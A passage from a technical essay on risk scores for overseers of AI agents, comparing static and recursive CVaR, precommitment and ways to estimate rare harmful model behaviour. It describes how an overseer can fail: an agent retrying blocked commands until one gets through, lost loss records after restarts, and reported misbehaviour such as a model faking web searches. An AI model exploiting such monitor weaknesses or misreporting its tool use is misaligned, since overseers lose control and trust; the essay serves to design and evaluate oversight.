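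Two customers can therefore make identical deposits, and only the one who meant to avoid a report has committed a crime. Banks can't see that purpose directly. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should not assume structuring, but it may need to check the account's history and the nature of the transactions.

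FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and four other regulators gave similar guidance. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if a customer's transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. Deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report.

An amendment to the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the threshold for large-cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000. The U.S. Congress record lists the bill as reported to the full House, with the last action on March 19, 2026. The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds and rules that reflect how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Because the limit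 restarts daily, a customer could deposit $150,000 in cash at one bank over five business days without triggering a report with a $30,000 threshold, compared with $50,000 now.

An overseer of AI agents can improve on the pooling rule by recording every action it checks and keeping a total for the whole run, or for a rolling month, instead of resetting it each day. A test of purpose is less suitable as the main defence, because an agent that splits its work out of habit can do as much damage as one trying to avoid a limit. A ban on deliberate splitting would still be useful where overseers can't share records, for instance when an operator divides a task among agents from several companies. Like the structuring offence, it would apply to the person who arranged the split.

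## What consistency costs over many steps

Suppose an agent can leak a password only through a chain of five events. It copies a configuration file that contains the password, the copy ends up in a log, the log goes into a report, the report goes onto a public site, and a stranger finds the password. Each event has a 10% chance of happening once the previous one has. The leak counts as a loss of 1 and has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

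At a tail fraction of 10%, the static CVaR of this run is 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The recursive CVaR is 1, as if the leak were certain, because at every step the worst tenth of outcomes contains only runs in which the next event happens. An overseer that minimises recursive CVaR would accept a guaranteed loss of 0.9 to avoid this plan.

A score can be time-consistent without being this cautious. The exponential score is consistent, and with γ = 1 it scores this plan at 0.000017. The example is an extreme case for recursive CVaR, because the danger appears in stages whose probabilities exactly match the tail fraction. The recursive score was lower than the static one for the ten commands that each had a 1% chance of destroying a database.

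### How far apart the two scores can be

Iancu and colleagues worked out how much higher the recursive score can be. Let q be the tail fraction of the static score and q₁, q₂, …, qₙ the tail fractions at the n steps of the recursive one. If losses are never negative,

recursive CVaR ≤ K × static CVaR, where K = q/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), or 1 if that is larger.

A short proof uses the opponent who distorts the probabilities. In the static score, the opponent can make any course of events at most 1/q times as likely. In the recursive score, the limit is 1/(q₁ × … × qₙ). Dividing the recursive opponent's probabilities by K brings them within the static limit, but they then add up to 1/K instead of 1. The static opponent can assign the remaining probability to other outcomes without reducing the average loss, because no loss is negative. The static CVaR is therefore at least the recursive CVaR divided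 by K.

With five steps at 10%, the limit K is 0.1/0.1⁵ = 10,000, which the password example reaches exactly. With 1,000 steps, K is 10⁹⁹⁹, which is too large to limit anything in practice.

The formula also shows that the one-step tail fractions must multiply to at least q to keep the recursive score from ever exceeding the static one. For five steps and a q of 10%, a tail fraction of 63% at each step is enough, and the password example then scores 0.0001 under both measures. But the overseer then gives too little weight to dangers that depend on a single step. A 1% chance of losing 1 in one step has a static CVaR of 0.1 but would have a recursive score of only 0.016. With 1,000 steps, each tail fraction would have to be 99.8%, so the recursive score would be little more than the average loss.

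A designer may prefer the opposite guarantee, a recursive score that never falls below the static one. Any plan that passed the recursive limit would then also pass the static limit. Iancu and colleagues identified the lowest consistent, coherent score with this property. It starts with CVaR at tail fraction q. For a later situation whose probability, as seen from the start, is p, the tail fraction becomes

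(p − 1 + q)/p if p is above 1 − q, and otherwise zero, which means the worst case.

Suppose q is 10% and a situation has a probability of 98%. All other runs make up 2%, so at least 8 of the 10 percentage points in the tail must come from this situation, which makes its tail fraction at least 8/98, or 8.2%. If the situation has a probability of only 50%, the other runs could fill almost the entire tail, leaving room for only the very worst runs from this situation. To be safe, the score has to be based on the worst case.

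This guarantee is nearly useless for a long agent run. After a few uncertain actions, the probability of reaching any particular situation is usually below 90%. From then on, the overseer has to judge every action by the worst outcome it considers possible, and for an agent with permission to delete a database, that outcome is often deleting it.

Recursive CVaR can approximate the static score more accurately from below than from above, at least over two steps. If each step has ten equally likely outcomes and q is 10%, the best recursive CVaR that never exceeds the static score uses a tail fraction of 32% at both steps. The static score is then at most 3.2 times as high. The best recursive CVaR that never falls below the static score can be 10 times as high as it.

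For longer runs, it is hard to calculate how close an approximation from below is. Iancu and colleagues give an algorithm for CVaR that takes time proportional to N to the power n², where N is the number of outcomes per step and n is the number of steps. With ten outcomes per step, this power is 10⁴ for two steps and 10²⁵ for five. They prove that the calculation is NP-hard for law-invariant coherent measures in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

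### Whether the extra caution describes a real danger

Another example from Iancu and colleagues, adapted here to an agent, shows what the recursive score assumes. An agent updates two copies of a database in turn. Each update has the same probability of success, either 40% or 60%, but nobody knows which. If exactly one update succeeds, the copies disagree and cause 100 minutes of downtime; otherwise there is none. A standard procedure always causes 50 minutes of downtime.

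The overseer scores a plan by its average loss under the less favourable of the two probabilities. At the start, the chance that exactly one update succeeds is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% under either probability, so the two updates score 48, which is better than the standard procedure. After the first update, the overseer scores the plan again. If the first update succeeded, the danger is that the second fails, and if the first failed, the danger is that the second succeeds. Either has a probability of up to 60%, so the plan now scores 60 and the overseer wishes it had chosen the standard procedure.

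A recursive score gives the plan 60 from the start and avoids the regret. But the average downtime is 48 minutes whichever of the two probabilities is correct, and it can reach 60 only if the probability changes between updates in the most damaging way. A defender of static scores can fairly object that the overseer would reject the better plan because of a danger that doesn't exist.

The recursive score of 60 is correct if an attacker can interfere with each update after seeing how the last one went, because such an attacker can produce exactly this pattern. The choice between the scores therefore depends partly on whether the overseer is uncertain about a fixed fact, such as a tool's reliability, or about conditions that can change during the run.

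Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, make a more general case for recursion. Their planner doesn't know the true probabilities and updates its beliefs as data arrive. They object that under a static score, the best plan can stop being the best simply because new information arrives, so they reapply the risk measure at every step to the beliefs held at that moment. They also argue that static scoring leads to higher costs, but their derivation doesn't support this. It proves that a plan's recursive score is at least as high as its static score, but not which method finds lower-cost plans.

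### Three ways to deal with a later change of mind

An overseer that keeps using CVaR can handle the reversals in three ways. A naive overseer picks the best plan by its current score, then recalculates at the next step and switches if another plan now looks better. A precommitted overseer keeps the rule it chose at the start. The third kind also recalculates, but it accounts for this in advance by choosing only among plans it will actually carry out. Economists call this consistent planning, an idea Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s, and finance researchers call the result an equilibrium strategy.

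*Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) describes consistent planning as a game between the decision maker's present and future selves. The planner first works out what it will choose at the last step, using the score it will have then. It then works backward to the first step, finding the best choice at each step while taking the later choices as given.

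An equilibrium planner and a recursive score both work backwards, but a recursive score computes each step's score from the next step's score. The equilibrium planner uses only the next step's decision, then applies ordinary CVaR to the final losses that follow from it.

The full version of Gagne and Dayan's decision tree shows what these three approaches and recursive CVaR lead an agent to do. As before, a tenth of runs reach a choice between a certain loss of 2 and a gamble that loses 4 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise. The full tree also has an exit at the start that always loses 6. Whichever option the agent takes at the later choice, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 7 after three further pieces of bad luck.

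Measured from the start, at a tail fraction of 10%, continuing and then gambling scores about 1.4, while continuing and then taking the certain loss scores about 2. Once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble scores about 4 and the certain loss still scores about 2.

The naive overseer continues, intending to gamble, but then takes the certain loss. The precommitted overseer continues and gambles. The equilibrium overseer knows it will refuse the gamble, so it scores continuing at 2, which is lower than the exit's 6, and continues. Recursive CVaR counts the remote loss of 7 in full at the start, so an overseer that uses it takes the exit.

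The table shows the average loss in the worst tenth of runs. In the original example, the naive and equilibrium overseers get the same result. In the last column, the exit carries a loss of 1.7 instead of 6, which makes their results differ.

| Overseer | Exit loses 6 | Exit loses 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Precommitted | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Equilibrium | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Recursive | 6.0 | 1.7 |

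Precommitment necessarily does best in both columns, because the table measures losses by the score that the precommitted overseer minimises. The naive overseer never gets the 1.4 it planned for. When exiting adds little loss, the equilibrium overseer avoids this mistake by leaving at the start.

In Gagne and Dayan's grid problem, the precommitted agent heads for the goal even from the bottom row, but if it had started there with the same tail fraction, it would have turned back. Two agents in the same position, facing the same dangers, therefore act differently because they started in different places. Someone who has to approve the next move may find this hard to accept.

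Research on investment suggests that naive re-scoring can be the worst option. *Naive Markowitz Policies* (2022) studies an investor who weighs the average of final wealth against its variance, a measure of spread, and solves the problem again at every moment. It finds that this naive investor takes more risk than the other types and ends up with an inefficient strategy, meaning that another would give the same average wealth with less variance. In *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020), where the investor tries to maximise median wealth, the naive investor's risk grows without limit as the end date approaches.

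A planner following an equilibrium strategy does what it planned, but *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) points out that such strategies are not optimal for the original problem, and so are not time-consistent in the strict sense. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) finds that equilibrium strategies tend to be less risky than precommitted ones over long periods, but that over short periods an equilibrium investor who penalises the square of VaR takes noticeably more risk than a precommitted one.

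### Two studies of retirement saving

Forsyth (2020), in *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*, asked directly whether it pays to be time-consistent. He considered a 35-year-old who saves $20,000 a year for 30 years and decides every year how much to hold in US stocks and how much in safe government bills, without borrowing. The saver wants a high average final wealth and a good average in the worst 5% of outcomes. Forsyth fitted a market model with sudden crashes to US data from 1926 to 2017 and simulated 2.56 million savers for each strategy. He adjusted the strategies to have similar medians, so that he could compare their tails. All amounts are in thousands of dollars after inflation, and because they measure wealth, higher is better:

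| Strategy | Average | Median | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 2,433 | 1,067 | 683 |
| Always 40% in stocks | 1,162 | 1,084 | 598 |
| Equilibrium | 1,341 | 1,079 | 530 |

The equilibrium strategy did worse in the tail than a fixed mix that uses no forecasting, although protecting the tail was half of its purpose. In the worst 5% of outcomes, investors ended on average with less than the $600,000 they had paid in. Forsyth's calculations were less precise for this strategy, with an error of perhaps 9%, but he estimates that an exact solution would have a tail average of at most $540,000, which is still worse than the fixed mix.

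The difference comes from the threshold that separates the tail from the other outcomes. The equilibrium saver chooses a new threshold every year, in proportion to current wealth. Forsyth proves that for a saver who invests a single sum at the start, the share in stocks then depends only on the date and not on past returns. With yearly contributions, it depends only weakly on past returns. The precommitted saver keeps the original threshold, about $807,000, and can respond to being ahead or behind. Forsyth argues that people also think this way, because the level they fear falling below is not a constant share of their wealth. Someone with a billion dollars might worry about ending up with less than 50 million, and someone with one million about ending up with less than 500,000.

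*Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (Dang and Chen, 2026) repeated the comparison with a second risk measure, the buffered probability of exceedance (bPoE). bPoE is CVaR in reverse, since it starts with a disaster level and gives the size of the tail whose average loss is that level. For plan X, with a disaster level of 1.5 hours of downtime, bPoE is 5%, because the worst 5% of runs lose 1.5 hours on average (2.5% lose 2 hours and another 2.5% lose 1 hour).

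They used the same saver and almost the same market model, fitted to data from 1926 to 2014. The disaster level was $669,000, the tail average that precommitted CVaR achieved. In thousands of dollars:

| Strategy | Average | Median | Average of the worst 5% | bPoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, precommitted | 2,441 | 1,108 | 669 | 5.0% |
| bPoE, precommitted | 2,463 | 1,122 | 665 | 5.2% |
| CVaR, equilibrium | 2,140 | 1,618 | 476 | 19.0% |
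| bPoE, equilibrium | 2,134 | 952 | 673 | 4.6% |

With precommitment, the two measures lead to practically the same strategy, and Dang and Chen prove that this is not a coincidence. In equilibrium, the strategies differ greatly. The CVaR saver's threshold moves between zero and more than $3.5 million as wealth changes. For the bPoE saver, more than 80% of the calculated thresholds are between about $670,000 and $800,000, because the fixed disaster level keeps them in a narrow range. Planning around one's own later decisions therefore need not make the worst outcomes much worse, as long as the risk measure is tied to a fixed amount.

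The equilibrium CVaR strategy has by far the highest median, so a saver who cares about the typical outcome might prefer it. One weakness of the bPoE strategy is that it puts everything into stocks if wealth is very low and little time remains, when the saver can no longer do much about the disaster level.

Dang and Chen reused most of Forsyth's set-up, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. A more basic reason for caution in applying either result to agents is that the precommitted saver does well partly by taking more risk after falling behind, which gives the savings a chance to recover. An overseer with a fixed threshold likewise stops guarding against rare disasters once a run has used up that threshold. A saver may welcome the extra risk, but the owner of a damaged database probably wants the agent to become more careful.

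By contrast, past losses don't affect the choices of an overseer that recalculates CVaR at every step, because by translation invariance they add the same amount to every option's CVaR. The overseer is as strict after 12 hours of downtime as before. This property, which makes the equilibrium saver unresponsive, could be an advantage in an overseer, although the reversals would still be a problem.

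### When the overseer changes during the run

Forsyth argues that a precommitted CVaR strategy is also the best strategy for a different goal, which combines a high average with a small expected shortfall below a fixed target. Anyone who adopts that goal after the start has no reason to deviate, which is Forsyth's reply to the common objection that people won't stick to a precommitment. Software is easier to hold to that goal than a person is, because it applies a stored threshold until someone changes it.

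Consistency is difficult because the overseer may change during a run. Over a long run, the server may restart, the model that reviews actions may be updated, or the overseer may escalate a decision to a person who has never seen the original rule. By contrast, the investors in Forsyth's paper and in Dang and Chen's paper each control their account for all 30 years.

A restart that erases the record can undo the precommitment. Suppose the threshold is 10 hours of downtime and the run has already lost 9. Losing 5 more would put the total 4 hours over the threshold. But if a restart erases the record of the first 9 hours, the overseer counts only the 5 new ones, which are below the threshold, and gives them no weight. If the restart also erases the threshold and the overseer calculates a new one, it has become a naive overseer. The threshold and the losses so far therefore have to be stored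 outside the overseer, where the agent can't change them.

An updated overseer may have better estimates of the probabilities, and it should use them. Precommitment fixes only the threshold, so the action can still change. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, a precommitted overseer allows the gamble because it goes wrong only 10% of the time. If a new version of the overseer learned that the gamble goes wrong more than about a third of the time, it would choose the certain loss under the same threshold. A defender of static scores can therefore answer Lin, Ren and Zhou's complaint by saying that new information may change the decision as long as it doesn't change the definition of the tail.

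Defenders of recursive scores can reply that these scores need much less of this record-keeping. A new overseer that knows the current situation and the one-step risk measure will calculate the same score as the previous overseer, whatever the run has lost so far. The exponential score has the same advantage if γ stays fixed. But to enforce a limit that passes from step to step, the new overseer also has to know the current limit.

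Handing a decision to a person is harder, because a person is unlikely to calculate an expected excess over a threshold that someone else chose. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, a reviewer who reaches the choice sees a 10% chance of losing 4 and may well insist on the certain loss of 2. An overseer that expects this should plan as an equilibrium overseer would and score the plan using the reviewer's likely decision.

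The chance of such a handover can decide whether precommitment is worthwhile. Let r be the probability that someone else makes the later choice and refuses the gamble. Almost all of the worst tenth of runs reach that choice, so the plan to continue and gamble scores about 1.4 × (1 − r) + 2 × r. If taking the exit at the start loses 1.7, an overseer should continue only if r is below about one half.

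## Whether rare losses can be estimated while the agent runs

All of these scores depend on probabilities, including those of events the overseer has rarely or never seen. The overseer can estimate these probabilities by sampling, which means playing out many possible continuations of the run in a copy or simulation of the agent's environment. Severe losses are rare, so most samples contain none.

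With 20 sampled outcomes, the worst 5% is a single outcome, so the estimated CVaR at that tail fraction is the largest of the 20 losses. Even with the 200 samples per step that Pan and colleagues use, 100 hours of downtime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring is missing from the samples 98% of the time, and the estimated CVaR at a tail fraction of 10% is 0. In the other 2% of cases, the estimate is at least 5 hours. The estimates average out to the true value of 0.1 hours, but none of them is close to it.

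A long run makes the requirement stricter. If an overseer accepts a 5% chance of error over 10,000 steps and divides it equally among them, each step's bound may fail at most 5 times in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 trials without a failure.

### Estimates inside estimates

In a recursive score, estimation errors compound from step to step and can push the score upwards. Suppose a command leads to one of ten equally likely situations, and in each the agent takes the fast route from plan X, which has a 5% chance of causing two hours of downtime. The CVaR at a tail fraction of 10% is 1 hour in every situation, so the recursive score is also 1 hour.

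With 20 samples per situation, the estimate is the average of the two largest losses. It is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 36%, 38% and 26%, so it is slightly too low on average. But the outer CVaR uses only the worst tenth of the situations, which out of ten is the one with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is high only because of bad luck in the sampling. At least one of the ten estimates is 2 in 95% of cases, and the recursive score is then twice as high as it should be.

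The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the overseer draws 20 samples at the first step, and then 20 more from each of those at every later step, five steps require 3.2 million samples and ten require about ten trillion.

Pooling samples from equivalent situations solves both problems. An overseer that recognises the ten situations as equivalent can combine their 200 samples into one estimate, which lies between 0.7 and 1.3 about three quarters of the time. If a ten-step run can pass through only 1,000 distinct situations per step, taking 20 samples for each situation requires 200,000 in total. For a language-model agent, however, pooling requires a model to identify similar situations, and that model's mistakes cause errors in the score.

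### How many runs a learner needs

For a fixed plan, the static CVaR is the easiest of the tail scores to estimate from complete runs. With the threshold fixed, at most a fraction q of runs have an excess, and no excess is larger than the greatest possible loss M. The standard error after N runs is therefore at most

M / √(qN).

This formula does not depend on the number of steps in a run. If losses can reach 100 hours and the tail fraction is 1%, reducing the standard error to one hour takes up to a million runs. An overseer can collect these runs beforehand, but midway through a new run it needs to estimate the expected excess from the current situation, and it has far fewer comparable records for that.

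The number of runs needed to estimate the exponential score depends on γM, the risk aversion times the greatest possible loss. An outcome with loss M can noticeably affect the score when its probability is as low as e^(−γM), so the learner has to see such outcomes. At γ = 0.1 per hour, that probability is 1 in 22,000 for M = 100 hours and 1 in 485 million for M = 200 hours. If every step can add to the loss, M grows with the length of the run, and the number of runs needed can grow exponentially. Lowering γ as M rises avoids this, but makes the score less sensitive to losses of any given size.

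Recursive CVaR has a similar problem. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an upper bound on the number of runs needed to find a nearly optimal plan. For H steps and tail fraction q, the bound contains the smaller of two factors:

1/q^(H−1) and 1/(the smallest positive probability of visiting any situation).

The rest of the bound grows as H³/q². In the earlier example of a password that leaks through five events, each with a 10% chance, the first factor is 10⁴ because the agent reaches the point before the last event only once in 10,000 runs, yet recursive CVaR gives that point full weight. The paper also proves that some problems require exploring such critical but hard-to-reach situations. The first factor is 10⁹⁹⁹ for a run of 1,000 steps, and the second doesn't help much if the agent can reach very unlikely situations.

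A simulator that can start from any situation removes the wait. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds for this case. They discount later rewards by a factor g per step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − g) steps. For S situations, A actions and a permitted error of ε, the lower bound grows as

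(1 − gq) × S × A / ((1 − g)⁴ × q × ε²).

Making the horizon ten times longer therefore requires about 10,000 times as many samples, or about 100 times as many if the permitted error grows with the horizon. Reducing the tail fraction from 10% to 1% requires about eleven times as many. These increases are large but no longer exponential. This gives an overseer a strong reason to keep snapshots of the agent's sandbox, so that it can study a dangerous situation without waiting for the agent to reach it again. The factor S remains a serious obstacle for language-model agents.

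### Extrapolating from small tests

Another way to deal with rare events is to measure how close a model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given harmful behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if the model refuses the query in every test.

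Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly at high scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the forecast for the highest probability is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

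They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

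The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also forecast power-seeking and self-preservation, but they used multiple-choice questions rather than agents taking actions.

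### Making rare failures common

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed sentence with a judge that rates whole responses. To find enough harmful responses, they use importance sampling, altering the model's internal activations to make such responses more likely. They sample from the altered model and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the change raises the probability of a harmful response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, each harmful sample gets a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples are then harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

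The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded in one particular way. An overseer that estimates a command's risk by looking up a similar past one could be wrong by as much.

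Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model rarely produces one type of harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model has a 1 in 20,000 chance of deleting a database and the same chance of leaking a password, but the altered model deletes the database in 10% of samples and leaks the password in one per million. With 500 samples, the estimate almost always omits the leak and is about half the true risk. If a leak does appear, it has a weight of 50, and the estimate is about 1,000 times too high.

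Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering, and the method requires access to the model's parameters. Their formula for multi-turn conversations multiplies the weights of the turns, which is a problem for long runs. If the average squared weight grows by 1% per step, it grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, and the number of samples needed grows with it. Altering the agent at only a few critical steps would limit the growth.

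Splitting avoids these weights by always sampling from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a set of partly written responses at intervals, copies the ones that look dangerous and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 equally weighted responses look dangerous. The method can replace them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 2%, so each counts for 0.04%. If five of the copies end in harm and no other response does, the estimate is 0.2%. Estimates made this way are correct on average, even if the method picks poorly which responses to copy.

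A good version of splitting was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling at estimating the probability of a toxic story, which was 1.24 in 100,000. Its estimates averaged within about 4% of the reference value over 40 repetitions, but their standard deviation was 2 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself. A version that chose what to copy only by how toxic the text already was did worse than direct sampling. Splitting would suit agents in a sandbox, where an overseer can copy a half-finished run.

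An evaluator who can't see a model's weights can use its outputs alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates random prompts, keeps the most extreme fraction, searches for more prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeats. If two rounds each keep 10% of the prompts, and 30% of the last set reaches the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The paper estimates the chance of excessively long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are artificial and built from another model's vocabulary, so the result can help compare models but isn't a rate for real use. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a similar series of stages to estimate the chance of a violation per turn when a given share of users is hostile. Its bound on overestimation holds across all stages at once.

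### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared such forecasts with what happened after a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the real rates.

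Forecasts for three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, but the simulation was better for categories whose rates changed substantially.

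Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences matter even more for agents, whose tools depend on files and servers outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked these aids, the judge did so only 11.6% of the time. Even a convincing simulation can get rare failures wrong, since a realistic reply to a delete command is no evidence of how often the real backup fails.

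The sample also has to be large enough. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### A safety margin that the agent can defeat

Conformal prediction, which Chen suggests for estimating charges, does not assume that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose an overseer has estimated the harm of 999 past actions and later learned the true harm of each. It sorts the errors (true harm minus estimate) and uses the 950th smallest as its margin. If the next action is exchangeable with the others, meaning every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely, its error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the margin.

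With n past cases, the smallest failure probability this method can guarantee with a finite margin is 1/(n + 1). A limit of 5 in a million therefore requires at least 199,999 actions whose true harm is known. An overseer can reduce this number by calibrating on whole runs, as DreamGuard does for its alarm thresholds. If the overseer records the largest error in each of 19 past runs and uses the largest of these as its margin, the chance of exceeding that margin anywhere in a new, exchangeable run is at most 5%. But the guarantee limits only how often errors exceed the margin, not by how much, a weakness it shares with VaR.

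An agent that reacts to the overseer breaks exchangeability, for example by retrying blocked commands. Suppose the overseer badly underestimates the risk of 4% of dangerous commands and lets them through. If these errors are independent, an agent that keeps rewriting a blocked command has a 56% chance of getting a version through within 20 attempts. Every dangerous command that passes is then one whose risk the overseer underestimated, although such errors were rare in the calibration data. This can happen without any intent to evade the overseer, because trying another command after a refusal is normal behaviour.

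The overseer's decisions also distort the data. Blocking an action prevents anyone from observing its outcome, so later calibration sets contain few of the actions that looked most dangerous.

Chen leaves this problem to adaptive methods, which can keep the long-run share of failures near a target even if behaviour changes, but correct the margin only after it has failed. A method that fails on 5% of actions in the long run would also not meet the condition of Chen's budget theorem over 10,000 actions, because the theorem requires all the bounds to hold simultaneously.

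### When the probabilities are slightly wrong

Even a tiny error in the probabilities can change a tail score by any amount. Shapiro and Li prove this by taking a loss distribution and moving a small probability ε to a distant loss K. CVaR is a minimum of averages over different thresholds, and so is concave in the probabilities: the score of a mixture is at least the mixture of the scores. The new score is therefore at least

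(1 − ε) × the old score + ε × K,

which grows without limit as K does. The result covers law-invariant coherent measures in general, if the underlying probabilities are continuous. Their proof assumes positive homogeneity, which the exponential score lacks, but the same inequality holds for that score because the logarithm is concave.

The scores differ greatly in how fast they react. Suppose a plan seems harmless but has an overlooked one-in-a-million chance of a large loss. With a tail fraction of 10% and γ = 0.1 per hour, the correct scores in hours are:

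| Score | Overlooked loss of 100 hours | Overlooked loss of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| VaR | 0 | 0 |
| Static CVaR | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Exponential score | 0.2 | 9,862 |
| Recursive CVaR, if the loss follows six 10% chances in a row | 100 | 10,000 |

VaR is robust in this sense, but only because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold. Shapiro and Li note that some researchers consider CVaR's sensitivity an advantage because it takes large losses into account. An overseer should want a score that reacts to a real disaster. But the exponential and recursive scores can depend almost entirely on a probability that no feasible number of samples could confirm.

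Rare losses are easier to estimate when the possible loss is limited. If no run can lose more than M, moving a probability of ε between outcomes changes the static CVaR by at most εM/q, where q is the tail fraction. Small errors can still add up over a long run. An error of one in a million at each of 10,000 steps can shift 1% of the probability for the whole run. With M = 100 hours and q = 10%, the CVaR could then be wrong by as much as 10 hours. Restricting the agent's permissions reduces M, which makes the risk both smaller and easier to estimate.

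### Errors in the harm scores

Collecting more samples doesn't correct a judge's labelling errors. Suppose 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful response but also 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. As the sample grows, the measured rate approaches about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate. Splitting and importance sampling can make this worse, because they concentrate on outputs that the judge rates as harmful, including those it rates wrongly.

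Errors in the size of a loss also affect the scores differently. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 hours, but an overseer records the loss as 50 hours. The static CVaR falls by half, while the exponential score at γ = 0.1 falls from 11.6 to 0.15.

Pan and colleagues cite their method's false positive rate of 36.7% and false negative rate of 3.9% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as evidence that its risk evaluation is reliable. But for all seven systems compared, the false negative rate equals the attack success rate, and the false positive rate equals 100% minus the share of tasks completed. Even an agent with no defence, which can't raise a false alarm, has a "false positive rate" of 43.3%. These rates measure the agents' overall performance, so they don't show how accurate the risk ratings are.

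None of the agent experiments described so far compares a static score with a recursive one. The direct comparisons come from Gagne and Dayan's small decision problems. Chen's method of replaying recorded proposals would suit a test on agents, because an overseer could judge the same proposals under each score. With 1,000 runs of a plan like X, the estimate of the static CVaR would have a standard error of about 0.05 hours, small enough to distinguish 1.25 hours from 1. But if a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 runs would contain no example of it.
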